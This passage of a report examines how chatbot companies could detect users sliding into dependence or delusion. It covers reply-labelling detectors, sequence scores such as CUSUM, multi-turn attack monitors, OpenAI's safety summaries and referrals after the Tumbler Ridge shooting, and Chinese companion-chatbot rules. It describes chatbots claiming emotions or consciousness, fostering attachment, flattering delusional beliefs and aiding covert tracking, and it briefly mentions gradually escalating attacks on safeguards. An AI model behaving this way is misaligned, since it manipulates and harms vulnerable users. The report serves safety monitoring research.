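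The risk scores matter most for detection. Whatever Character.AI uses them for, scores that help a safety team find vulnerable users would also help a buyer who wanted to exploit them. Deleting the text and keeping only labels, as OpenAI and MIT did in their study of heavy users, removes the most intimate material but keeps records similar to these scores. A short retention period protects users better, but a company that deletes both text and labels after 30 days can't recognize a user who became dependent over three months. OpenAI's temporary safety notes are one attempted compromise. A company could also keep one weekly score per account for a few months and then delete it, which would preserve most trajectories while limiting what a future owner could buy.

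## Detectors that score a whole sequence

A company that scores each account weekly needs a way to label messages and a rule for combining the labels over time. In November 2026, Akpinar and colleagues at Microsoft published a system for labelling messages. It evaluates only the chatbot's replies, not how the user is doing.

### Labelling replies instead of users

Akpinar and colleagues measure chatbot behaviours that could plausibly lead to harm, because telemetry can't show the harm itself. This protects users' privacy and focuses on the chatbot's side of the conversation, which the company can change.

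They chose eight behaviours that people can define narrowly and recognise in a single reply.

| Behaviour | Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming consciousness | Saying it is self-aware or wants to go on existing | Discussing theories of consciousness |
| Claiming human experience | Recalling its own childhood or career | Telling a clearly framed illustrative story |
| Claiming a body | Saying it is sitting beside the user | Describing its hardware |
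| Claiming emotions | "I miss you" | "I'm happy to help" |
| Reinforcing attachment | Asking the user to stay because it would be lonely | Offering to continue later |
| Encouraging users to replace people | Saying the user is better off with it than with friends | Saying it can complement other support |
| Promising unconditional agreement | Promising always to back the user | Supporting one decision |
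| Encouraging privacy violations | Helping to track someone secretly | Giving advice on the user's own accounts |

No suitable training data existed, so the team generated its own. For each behaviour, a program wrote 700 single messages and 300 longer scenarios designed to provoke it, leaving out requests for fiction or role-play. Several chatbots produced 47,062 usable replies, and a judge model, usually GPT-5.4, checked each reply three times for each behaviour. Of the final labels, 2.7% were positive. One person labelled 644 of the replies and agreed with the model on 92.4% of 2,959 labels. The team deliberately chose a sample with many positive examples, so this figure is not an estimate of accuracy on ordinary traffic.

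The detector is a cascade. For each behaviour, a simple classifier scores a numerical representation of the reply, with a threshold low enough to catch at least 90% of the positive examples used for tuning. The judge model examines only the replies that score above the threshold, and the cascade flags those that the judge also labels positive. The table shows results on human-labelled replies that the team had set aside, averaged over the eight behaviours. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), so it is high only when both are high.

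| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Reduction in judge calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier alone | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 100% |
| Judge model alone | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0% |
| Cascade | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 73% |

The cascade's F1 is only slightly higher than that of the judge alone, and the test set had only about 190 replies, with few examples of the rarer behaviours. The evidence that the cascade reduces judge calls is more convincing. On 10,066 replies from the public WildChat collection, it needed 97.1% fewer calls because the first stage screened out nearly every reply.

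### Flags in real conversations

Precision varied with the source of the conversations. Reviewers upheld 96.6% of the cascade's flags among 177 replies that Moore's team had published as annotated examples from delusional chats. In conversations with the companion chatbot Replika that users had posted on Reddit, estimated precision was 76.3% for the cascade and 38.1% for the simple classifier alone. The Replika estimates are based on 100 checked flags and have wide margins of error.

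Role-play probably explains some of the difficulty. The judge alone flagged 26.7% of the Replika replies for claiming a body, and about three quarters of those contained actions narrated between asterisks. A narrated hug could be a claim to have a body or just a convention of role-play. Nobody estimated recall on any of the real conversations, because reviewers looked only at flagged replies.

The team didn't check the precision of the flags on WildChat, and the published rates conflict. The cascade reportedly flagged 1.5% of replies and the judge alone 0.4%, but the cascade flags only what the judge confirms, so its rate should not be higher. The two figures may have been swapped. At these rates, a user who receives 1,000 replies a month would get 4 to 15 flags on average, so one flag means very little. In one flagged WildChat reply, the chatbot said it had once had an account on Roblox,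 a gaming platform.

Repeated flags may be more informative. Akpinar and colleagues ran the cascade on 6,237 replies from DelusionEval, the test built from the chats of people who had been through delusional spirals. A reply that came right after one flagged for reinforcing attachment was 7.3 times as likely as an average reply to have the same flag. For claims of emotion, the ratio was 3.6. Different behaviours also tended to appear in the same reply.

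This clustering does not necessarily mean that one such reply leads to another. Suppose half of all conversations contain a behaviour in a random 20% of replies and the other half never contain it. The average rate is 10%, but the rate after a reply with the behaviour is 20%, so the ratio is 2 even though the replies don't influence each other. DelusionEval probably exaggerates such differences because it uses stretches chosen for their high frequency of particular behaviours. A detector could use the clusters whatever their cause, but neither DelusionEval nor the 19 logs include harmless users for comparison.

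### What the replies don't show

Reply labels suit some parts of a delusional spiral well. Moore and colleagues found that the chatbot had misrepresented its sentience or abilities to every participant. But none of the eight behaviours covers confirming a false belief. A chatbot could tell a user every night that his theory will transform physics without showing any of the eight, as long as it does not promise to agree in future. The labels would therefore miss much of the flattery and agreement that Allan Brooks received. Microsoft could add a behaviour for this, but it would be harder to define, as Moore's team found with claims of grand significance.

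A detector that reads only the chatbot's replies would also miss the bookkeeper from the first section. His chatbot sympathises with him and writes polite excuses, which are ordinary things for a chatbot to do. The signs of trouble are in his own messages, where he mentions the ignored call and the late report. Those details would reach the detector only if the chatbot repeated them.

Akpinar and colleagues accept these limits and warn against using the flags to judge particular users or conversations. They call for research that links patterns of chatbot behaviour to independently measured outcomes. That link is far from certain because OpenAI and MIT's labels were only weakly related to how users fared. For now, the system is better suited to comparing chatbot versions than to identifying individual users.

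### Five ways to combine the labels

Suppose a company has a detector that covers both sides of the conversation, and calculates the share of each user's conversations that it flags each week. One user's shares over six weeks are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Another user's share is 0.8 in the third week and 0.1 in every other week. The table compares five scores at the end of week six, assuming that typical users average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1.

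| Score | Steady rise | One bad week |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum so far | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Running average of the last three weeks | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Latest week minus the user's average in weeks one and two | 0.50 | 0 |
| Latest week's distance from typical users, in standard deviations | 5 | 0 |
| Cumulative sum (explained below) | 0.75 | 0.10 |

The maximum ranks the wrong user higher, and it never decreases. It also tends to grow as the history gets longer, for the same reason that false alarms build up under an "any flag" rule. It is still useful for dangers that matter even if they appear only once, such as a suicide plan.

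A running average smooths out isolated mistakes but can hide real problems. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) found that averaging all the steps in an AI agent's task log diluted the faulty steps so much that standard outlier detectors worked poorly. A shorter window reduces the dilution but lets more noise through.

Comparing users with their own past accounts for people who always write emotionally. *PersonaDrift* (2025), which uses simulated conversations to study dementia monitoring, recommends a personal baseline for detecting gradual change. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) followed real users of Bing Copilot and WildChat and found that their behaviour changed comparatively little, so a large change might stand out. However, the study measured traits such as activity and linguistic complexity, not attachment or delusion. A personal baseline also fails if the user was already dependent when the record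 began. If the company keeps recalculating the baseline from recent weeks, a slow decline shifts the baseline too, which makes the decline harder to detect.

Measuring the distance from typical users is a form of anomaly detection, the search for data that differ from the usual pattern. It needs no examples of harm, which helps when confirmed cases are scarce. But it flags any rare behaviour, most of which is harmless.

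### How a cumulative sum works

A cumulative sum, often called CUSUM, adds up evidence that is too weak to justify an alarm in any single week. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. If x_t is the flagged share in week t, the score is

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k)

The score starts at zero, and the company raises an alarm when it exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k is the weekly share above which evidence accumulates. In weeks below k the score falls, but never below zero, so a long quiet period can't cancel out later trouble. With k = 0.25 and h = 0.6, the user whose share rises steadily gets these scores:

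| Week | Flagged share x_t | x_t − k | S_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | −0.15 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The alarm comes in week six. The user with one bad week reaches 0.55 in week three, then falls to 0.10 without an alarm. Lowering h to 0.3 would trigger the first user's alarm in week five, but would also trigger one for the second user.

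The choice of k follows from what the company expects harmless and harmful weeks to look like. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which applies the method to language models' reasoning, gives the general form. At each step, the score increases by log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)), where f₁(x) is the probability of the observation after the change and f₀(x) its probability before. If both follow bell curves with the same standard deviation σ and means μ₁ and μ₀, this becomes

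((μ₁ − μ₀)/σ²) × (x − (μ₀ + μ₁)/2)

The first factor only rescales the score, so k should be halfway between the two means. If harmless weeks average 0.1 and harmful weeks average 0.4, k should be 0.25.

*SafeDream* (2026), a detector of attempts to persuade a chatbot to ignore its safeguards, cites a proof that CUSUM minimises detection delay for a given rate of false alarms. The proof doesn't help much here, because it assumes that the company knows the distributions before and after the change, and that the change is abrupt. Nobody has measured what a harmful week looks like across many users, and dependence usually develops gradually.

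*SafeDream* also sets k equal to the harmless average, which is risky for long histories because the score no longer tends to fall back to zero after random rises. If a harmless user's share varies around that average with a standard deviation of 0.1, the score will pass 0.6 by chance after about a year on average. This hardly matters in a short conversation, but across hundreds of millions of accounts it would produce millions of false alarms a week.

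Thresholds may also fail when conditions change. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested whether such rules could detect a language model's behaviour drifting during a conversation. The researchers developed the rules on GPT-4o mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. CUSUM detected only 6 of 18 drifting conversations with the first model and 1 of 18 with the second. A simpler rule based on a baseline detected 11 with the first and 16 with the second, but raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 stable conversations, respectively. The CUSUM monitor could not raise an alarm before turn 40, six turns after the first planned change, so its design explains part of the failure. A chatbot company faces a similar problem whenever it updates its model, because a new style of reply can shift every user's score at once.

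### Unusual users who are fine

A novelist might write every evening about a woman who believes her radio is sending her orders. If the detector misclassifies half of the novelist's conversations as delusional, the novelist's weekly share is always 0.5, four standard deviations from the typical user's. With the settings above, CUSUM raises an alarm in her third week, sooner than for the user who is getting worse. Comparing her with a personal baseline would avoid this alarm, because her behavior has not changed.

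CUSUM would not work for a user whose husband has just died. She used to ask for recipes, but now she writes at two in the morning, cancels plans with friends and says that nobody else understands. Her flagged share jumps from 0 to 0.6, and CUSUM raises an alarm within two weeks. Yet the conversations may be helping her, and in three months she may be asking for recipes again. A company could wait to see whether the score falls, but it would then also wait while other users become dependent.

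Both women are unusual, but someone who lets a chatbot make every decision may look typical. Even if one user in 1,000 were in trouble and the most unusual 1% included all of them, they would make up only a tenth of that group.

In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) found that an ordinary conversation can look more suspicious than a harmful one. One of their scores depends partly on how far a conversation moves from its opening topic. They compared 750 gradually escalating attacks with 132 ordinary chats of the same length, and the ordinary chat scored higher in about 92% of pairings. Ordinary users change the subject more freely than attackers, who stick to a goal.

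### Two systems tested on staged conversations

Mishra and colleagues use the term "Conversational Risk Accumulation" for conversations in which every exchange looks acceptable but the conversation as a whole is harmful. Their framework, published in July 2026, tracks how the topic changes, how much sensitive information the chatbot has disclosed and whether it is refusing less often. Adding up the three signals with fixed weights worked little better than chance, so they trained a small neural network, CRA-Net, to combine them turn by turn. A variant, CRA-Net DA, is trained to rely less on features specific to one type of attack.

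In the same month, *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduced Recast, which tries to predict harm. After each turn, it estimates the probability that the conversation will first become unsafe in one turn, in two, in three, or later. It issues a warning if the probabilities for the next three turns add up to more than a threshold.

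The table compares results on each team's own data. The last row is calculated from the rates above it, on the assumption that one conversation in 1,000 is harmful.

| | CRA-Net | CRA-Net DA | Recast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 1,200 staged sessions of eight turns | Same | 10,000 staged conversations |
| Harmful conversations caught | About 90% | About 90% | 88.3% |
| False alarms | 0.8% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
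| Average turns of warning | 1.83 | 3.65 | 2.41 |
| Precision at 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The warning times are not directly comparable. Recast counts the turns from the warning to the first unsafe turn. Mishra and colleagues define their measure in one place as the turns from the warning to the start of the attack, and elsewhere as the turns left in the session. If the second definition is right, a warning with 1.83 of eight turns left could come well after the attack has started.

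CRA-Net's low false-alarm rate also depended heavily on the test data. Mishra and colleagues built the sessions from a limited set of templates. When they paraphrased the templates, CRA-Net's false-alarm rate rose from 0.8% to 42.5%, while CRA-Net DA's was 17.5%. They then trained both versions on five types of attack and tested them on 1,000 ordinary chats from ShareGPT, a public collection. With the original thresholds, CRA-Net flagged 80% of the chats and CRA-Net DA flagged all of them.

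The researchers solved this by using the ordinary chats to set a new threshold. They report that CRA-Net DA then flagged none of those chats and caught every attack, and they recommend this setting for real use. But the threshold rose only from 0.476 to 0.492, so all 1,000 chats must have scored between those values. They also report that recall on the test sessions rose from 90% to 100%. Raising a threshold can't increase recall on the same attacks, so the two recall figures can't both describe the same test.

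In a further test on attacks written by people, CRA-Net ranked the attacks above ordinary chats fairly well, but it caught only 20.7% of them with the threshold set on artificial data. It did even worse on types of attack missing from its training data, and in one such test it scored every harmless session above every harmful one. A company should therefore not expect a detector trained on attacks to recognise dependence, which neither team included.

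Recast caught a larger share of failures in longer conversations, but it also raised more false alarms. In conversations of up to three turns, it warned of 79.4% of failures and raised false alarms in 5.3% of harmless cases. In those of eight turns or more, the figures were 93.2% and 19.3%. Even eight turns is very short compared with months of chatting with a companion. Raising the warning threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 cut the overall false alarm rate from 18.6% to 9.8%, but it also cut the average warning time from 3.32 turns to 2.07.

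Staged attacks are also easier to define than psychological harm. Akpinar and colleagues observe that an attack has an adversary, a clear measure of success and an identifiable point of failure. We can say that Recast detects an attack two turns early because someone has marked the turn on which the chatbot fails, but the bookkeeper's month of conversations has no such turn.

A simpler alternative is to have a language model read the whole conversation. When Mishra and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the full transcripts of their eight-turn sessions, it separated harmful from harmless ones perfectly, at about $0.0003 per session. They consider this too slow and costly for live monitoring at scale. It would also mean sending private text to another company unless the chatbot's owner ran the model itself. The owner could still use a cheap sequence score to choose which histories the model reads.

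### Four shapes of escalation

Simulated conversations about mental health come closer to the problem. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, February 2026) introduced SIM-VAIL, which tests chatbots on simulated users with psychological vulnerabilities. It combines five vulnerabilities, including psychosis and insecure attachment, with six things a user might want, such as validation or emotional reliance, to create 30 simulated users. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each user three times with each of nine chatbots, making 810 conversations. A language model scored how concerning each chatbot reply was, from 1 to 10.

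The team then used a clustering algorithm to sort the conversations by how the scores changed, and described four shapes:

- Low risk: the scores hardly rise.
- Gradual escalation: the scores climb over many turns.
- Early escalation: the scores jump after the first turn and stay high.
- Recovery: the scores rise and then fall.

No single scoring rule suits all four. A personal baseline works for gradual escalation but may miss early escalation, because it has few normal turns to compare with. The maximum catches early escalation but still scores a recovered conversation as dangerous. CUSUM can detect both kinds of escalation, and its score falls during a recovery, though slowly if it has climbed far above the threshold.

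The algorithm returns as many groups as the researchers request, so the data don't prove that there are exactly four kinds of trajectory. The researchers also told the simulated users to provoke unsafe replies, and each conversation ended when they succeeded or after ten turns. Both the instructions and the stopping rule probably made escalation more common than in real life, and the stopping rule may have cut off some recoveries. Scores rose faster for simulated users with mania or psychosis than for those with depression or insecure attachment, which suggests that a detector for dependence may need to cover a longer period.

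Clinicians found the exchanges fairly realistic but often disagreed about how concerning the replies were. The correlation between two clinicians' ratings was only 0.41, slightly lower than the 0.49 between a clinician and the model. Any trajectory score built on such ratings will be very noisy. Weilnhammer and colleagues state that SIM-VAIL is for auditing chatbots, not for predicting the risk to individual users.

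One of their experiments shows why timing matters. They replaced the first seriously concerning reply in each conversation with a calmer one and let the conversation continue. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies scored about 0.4 points lower than in copies that kept the original reply. The effect was modest but showed no clear sign of fading.

### Scoring late alarms

Researchers who detect depression in social media posts have long measured how late an alarm comes. Since 2017, the eRisk shared tasks have given teams the same users' posting histories, one piece at a time. After each piece, a team's system can either raise an alert about the user, which it cannot withdraw, or wait for more. *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025* (Parapar, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with 102 depressed Reddit users and 807 others. The test data included other people's comments in each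 discussion as well as the user's own.

The original measure, Early Risk Detection Error (ERDE), gives each user a cost. A missed case costs 1, and correctly leaving a healthy user alone costs nothing. As *A Text Classification Framework for Simple and Effective Early Depression Detection* (2019) explains, a correct alert after k pieces of writing costs

1 − 1/(1 + exp(k − o))

where o is a deadline. With a deadline of 50, an alert costs 0.007 after 45 pieces, 0.5 after 50 and 0.993 after 55. A late alert therefore counts as almost the same as a miss. *Detecting Early Onset of Depression from Social Media Text* (2020) justifies this by the serious consequences of finding depression late. But the harm to a real person is unlikely to jump so sharply within ten posts.

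ERDE also penalizes false alarms lightly. In the first eRisk task, the penalty for each was 0.129, about the share of test users who were depressed. With the penalty set this way, alerting on everybody scores about the same as alerting on nobody. If a share p of users are depressed, missing them all adds an average penalty of p per user, and wrongly flagging everyone else adds p(1 − p). For example, in the 2025 results with a deadline of 5, a system that flagged everyone immediately had an ERDE of 0.11, while the system with the best F1 had 0.09 (lower is better).

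Since 2019, the organisers have also reported a latency-weighted F1. It multiplies F1 by a speed factor, which is 1 minus the median penalty over the correct alerts. The penalty for an alert after k pieces is

−1 + 2/(1 + exp(−0.0078(k − 1)))

The latency penalty rises from 0 after the first piece to about 0.03 after eight, 0.37 after 100 and 0.82 after 300. The best system in 2025 had an F1 of 0.85, with a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 0.94, at a median delay of eight pieces. Its latency-weighted F1 was 0.82, compared with 0.20 for the system that flagged everyone.

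These results look much better than any available for chatbot users, but one in nine people in the test was depressed. If only one in 1,000 were, the best system's precision would be under 3% at the same error rates.

The eRisk measures also count the delay from the start of the record rather than the start of the illness. Each user has one label for a history that spans years, so a system that recognises a depressed user from the first post gets the best possible score for speed. This is reasonable for finding people who may already be ill. But if someone asks a chatbot about spreadsheets for three months before becoming dependent on it, an alert on the first day would be a false alarm, even though the user later became dependent. A fair test of chatbot trajectories would count the delay from when the problem began. Someone who knows the user would have to supply that date.

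The tenth eRisk, in 2026, moved towards questioning people instead of only reading what they write. CLEF eRisk's *Call for Participation* lists a task in which participants converse with language models to detect depression. In the 2025 pilot, the models played invented people, and three clinicians had agreed on how depressed each person was meant to be.

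## From flags to action on individual accounts

When a chatbot company acts on a wrong alert, it affects a real person, whereas a wrong alert in eRisk lowers a research team's score by a fraction of a point. OpenAI's responses range from making ChatGPT more cautious, which the user may never notice, to contacting the police.

### Notes that carry over between conversations

In May 2026, OpenAI announced safety summaries, the temporary notes mentioned in the first section. If a conversation contains signs of serious danger, a model trained for safety reasoning writes a short factual note about them. ChatGPT uses the note in later conversations only if it is relevant to a serious safety concern. Psychiatrists and psychologists helped OpenAI decide when to create a note, how much earlier context to include and how long ChatGPT should use it.

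Suppose a user writes on Monday that she no longer wants to live, and on Thursday she opens a new conversation with a routine question about her medication. ChatGPT would probably just answer, but if it had a note about Monday's conversation, it might leave out dangerous details, ask how she is and suggest someone to call.

OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to recognise warning signs that build up within one long conversation. The table shows how much safe responses improved in tests built around difficult cases.

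| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

The notes are relevant only to the second row, because they carry information from one conversation to another. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could be a rise from 20% safe responses to 30%, or from 60% to 90%. In the first case, most responses in the test would still be unsafe.

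In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy matters because a mistake in a note can affect every conversation that uses it. If the lowest possible score is 1, an average of 4.34 could mean that most notes contain a small error, or that five in six are perfect and one in six is completely wrong.

OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the notes. This suggests that a mistaken note usually does little damage. But the result is an average, so it is weak evidence about the few harmless users most likely to receive a note, such as a crime novelist whose chatbot becomes evasive about poisons.

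Safety summaries are the closest thing to trajectory detection that OpenAI has described in ChatGPT itself, but they cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI named biology and cyber safety as areas where it might try similar methods next, and did not mention delusion or dependence. Delusion and dependence would be harder to cover. A note can record that a user said on Monday that she wanted to die, but the bookkeeper from the first section never wrote anything comparable, so a useful note about him would have to contain a judgement, such as "the user seems to be withdrawing from his family".

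### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a Canadian teenager for possible violent activity. Human reviewers examined the account, and OpenAI banned it but did not contact the police. OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning", which it required for a referral (O'Leary, 2026).

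On 10 February 2026, the account's owner, by then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and an educational assistant at her former school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and took her own life. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), she also injured about 25 people.

In a letter sent 16 days after the attack, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible. The new criteria allow for the possibility that someone is about to commit violence without having discussed the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. Under them, OpenAI would have referred the account to the police. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town and wrote that he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. Turki (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting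 Canada mass shooter*, reports that the province's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

The ban also did not keep her off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but the company discovered that she had used a second account only after her name became public. This is a serious weakness of bans for anyone trying to follow a trajectory, because a ban ends the record the company was watching, and if the person returns unrecognised, the new record starts with no history.

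British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in September. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) summarises the complaint, which alleges that members of the safety team recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. The complaint relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. If the allegation is true, the detection system and the first human review both worked, and the failure came afterwards.

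Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that OpenAI, in its defence in related lawsuits, claims ChatGPT refused the attacker's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These figures may show that the model behaved well in individual replies. They also suggest that a simple count of refusals per account would have been a strong signal, though we don't know how many refusals came before the ban or how many harmless users get as many.

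### When a flag justifies action

Let p be the chance that a flag is true, B the benefit of acting on a true case and C the cost of acting on a false alarm. On average, acting on the flag gains pB and loses (1 − p)C. It is worthwhile when the gain is larger, which means

p > C / (C + B)

Doctors use the same reasoning to decide whether to treat a patient before they are certain of the diagnosis. Only the ratio of C to B affects the result, so the units don't matter. The table uses invented values.

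| Action | C | B | Act when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest a break | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Refer to the police | 50 | 100 | 33% |

The same classifier can therefore be good enough for one action and far too weak for another. The hypothetical classifier in the first section had a precision of about 7%, with 80 true flags and 999 false ones among 100,000 users. If the company suggests a break to everyone flagged, it gains 80 × 20 and loses 999 × 1, for a net benefit of 601. If it refers them all to the police, it gains 80 × 100 and loses 999 × 50, for a net loss of 41,950.

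Human review can make referral worthwhile. Suppose reviewers uphold 72 of the 80 true flags and only 50 of the 999 false ones. Precision rises to 59%, and referring all 122 people has a net benefit of 4,700. But the rule applies to each flag separately, and some flags can fall below the threshold even when the average is above it. The reviewers might be confident about 60 of these people, including 57 true cases, and unsure about the other 62, including 15 true cases. A flag in the unsure group would then have only a 24% chance of being true. The company would do better to refer just the 60, which raises the net benefit to 5,550.

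B is also easy to overstate, because it includes only the harm that the action would prevent. If the police could stop only one planned attack in ten, B is a tenth of the harm of an attack. For someone with delusions, B could be negative. A user who believes that strangers are monitoring him may take a message from a safety team as proof.

### Why one missed case doesn't set the threshold

OpenAI's threshold missed a person who went on to kill eight people in the Tumbler Ridge attack. The attack alone can't tell us what a lower threshold would have done, because that depends on how many other accounts looked equally alarming in June 2025. If there were two others and neither owner became violent, the chance that any one of the three owners would become violent was one in three, about the level at which the police referral in the invented example becomes worthwhile. If there were 999 others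 and none of their owners became violent, the chance was 0.1%, and a referral would be justified only if B were more than 999 times C.

Some people would accept even that ratio to prevent a school shooting, and under the rule they could be right, because a large enough B justifies a very low threshold. But C may rise as referrals multiply. The police can investigate one weak lead properly, but a thousand may delay their response to a strong one.

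The missed case is also subject to selection bias. People know about this account because of what its owner did later, and they don't hear about flagged users who did nothing. The reviewers' assessment in June 2025 would be better evidence about OpenAI's decision, because they made it without knowing the outcome. If they recommended calling the police, as British Columbia alleges, their recommendation is a stronger argument against that decision than the attack itself.

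A successful referral doesn't show where to set the threshold either. In spring 2026, OpenAI reported a 25-year-old Florida man to the FBI after he told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), drawing on USA Today, reports that federal agents gave the local sheriff two months of his messages. Officers then visited the woman, who had saved many threatening texts from him. He pleaded guilty to three charges in August and received eight years' probation.

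The police could check the threat against evidence that OpenAI did not have, and some of what the user had typed may have been false. He told ChatGPT that he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, but his lawyer later said that he owned no guns (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*).

To judge its threshold, OpenAI would need to know what happened to the people it referred and to a sample of those it reviewed but did not refer. It has published only the total number of referrals to law enforcement, which was more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026, or about one for every 4.5 million weekly users. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company gave no baseline for comparison. Regular reports are due to begin in early 2027, and they would be much more useful if they included how many referrals turned out to be mistaken.

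### What a false alarm costs

The values of C above are invented, and OpenAI's descriptions of its safety features don't include measurements of the real harms. Some of these harms fall on the person flagged. If police come to a novelist's door to ask about her latest chapter, she will probably be frightened, and her neighbours may suspect her of wrongdoing. A wrongly banned user can appeal to OpenAI, but a message to a relative can leave a lasting impression that the user is unstable, even after everyone agrees that the message was a mistake.

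Every review also intrudes on someone's privacy, even if it ends in no action. In the example above, reviewers read the private conversations of 999 harmless people to find 80 who needed help. OpenAI limits reviewers' access to user information and requires confidentiality, but a stranger still reads what the users wrote.

虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article about the Florida case, warns that other users may censor themselves for fear of monitoring, making those who need help harder to find. This is plausible but unmeasured. OpenAI estimates that in October 2025 about 1.2 million users a week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If 5% of them stopped mentioning it, ChatGPT would no longer direct 60,000 people a week to a helpline, and OpenAI's count would fall even if just as many users were suicidal.

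Finally, review is time-consuming and unpleasant. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up with the disturbing messages. One member felt that she read people's diaries for a living. The hypothetical classifier would flag about 9.7 million of ChatGPT's weekly users. If each user took ten minutes to review and each reviewer read for 30 hours a week, OpenAI would need about 54,000 reviewers. A stricter classifier would reduce the workload but miss more true cases.

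### Trusted Contact and other responses

Asking for permission beforehand can reduce the harm from a false alarm. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a feature that lets an adult user name another adult, who has a week to accept the role. If automated systems later detect that the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then examines the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they also see signs of serious danger, the contact receives a brief message that says self-harm came up and suggests checking in, but includes no details from the chat.

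OpenAI acknowledges that a notification may not always reflect what the user is going through. A mistaken one should still do less harm than an unexpected call from the police, since the user chose the contact and knows a message may come. The feature's weakness is coverage, because users must sign up while they are well enough to want it, must have someone to name, and can remove the contact at any time. An isolated user may have nobody to name, and a user in a delusional spiral may remove the one person who doubts the delusion.

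The table compares this feature with OpenAI's other responses, most of which the company describes in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026).

| Response | Reason | Who else is told |
|---|---|---|
| Safety summary | Suicide, self-harm or harm to others | Nobody |
| Message to a trusted contact | Serious concern about self-harm | An adult the user chose |
| Message to a parent | Possible acute distress in a teenager with a linked account | The parent |
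| Ban | Serious breach of the rules, including planning violence | Usually nobody |
| Police referral | Imminent and credible risk to others | The police |

Trained staff review a case before OpenAI sends a message to a contact or parent. For the most serious threats to others, a further investigation follows, based on structured criteria, and mental health experts help with difficult cases.

None of these responses is designed for delusion or dependence. Someone in a delusional spiral would trigger them only after starting to talk about suicide or violence, when the false belief may already be months old. ChatGPT sometimes suggests a break after extended use, which could help a dependent user and is only a minor interruption for other users.

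### What the law requires

China has the most direct rules. Its Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction, and exclude work assistants, customer service bots and other tools that don't provide such interaction. It is unclear whether they cover a general chatbot that people use both for spreadsheets and for comfort. Latham & Watkins considers it unlikely that the rules reach providers outside China (*China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026).

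The final text, available in full in a Japanese law firm's translation, シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), sets out several duties that bear on detection:

- Providers must promptly identify safety risks that users face, while protecting their privacy and personal information.
- If a user shows extreme emotional swings, the service must produce calming content and encourage the user to seek help.
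- If a user is clearly in a life-threatening situation, such as attempting suicide, or is suffering a major financial loss, the provider must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.
- If the provider finds that a user is tending towards excessive dependence or addiction, it must use pop-ups or similar notices to remind the user that the content comes from an AI.
- Every two hours of continuous use, the service must remind any user, dependent or not, to watch the time.

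The Chinese rules require providers to collect users' ages and details such as an emergency contact at registration, whereas naming a contact through Trusted Contact is optional. The rules also forbid services from pandering to users so much that it makes them dependent and damages their real relationships. Fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when someone is harmed, but regulators can also order a provider to stop the service.

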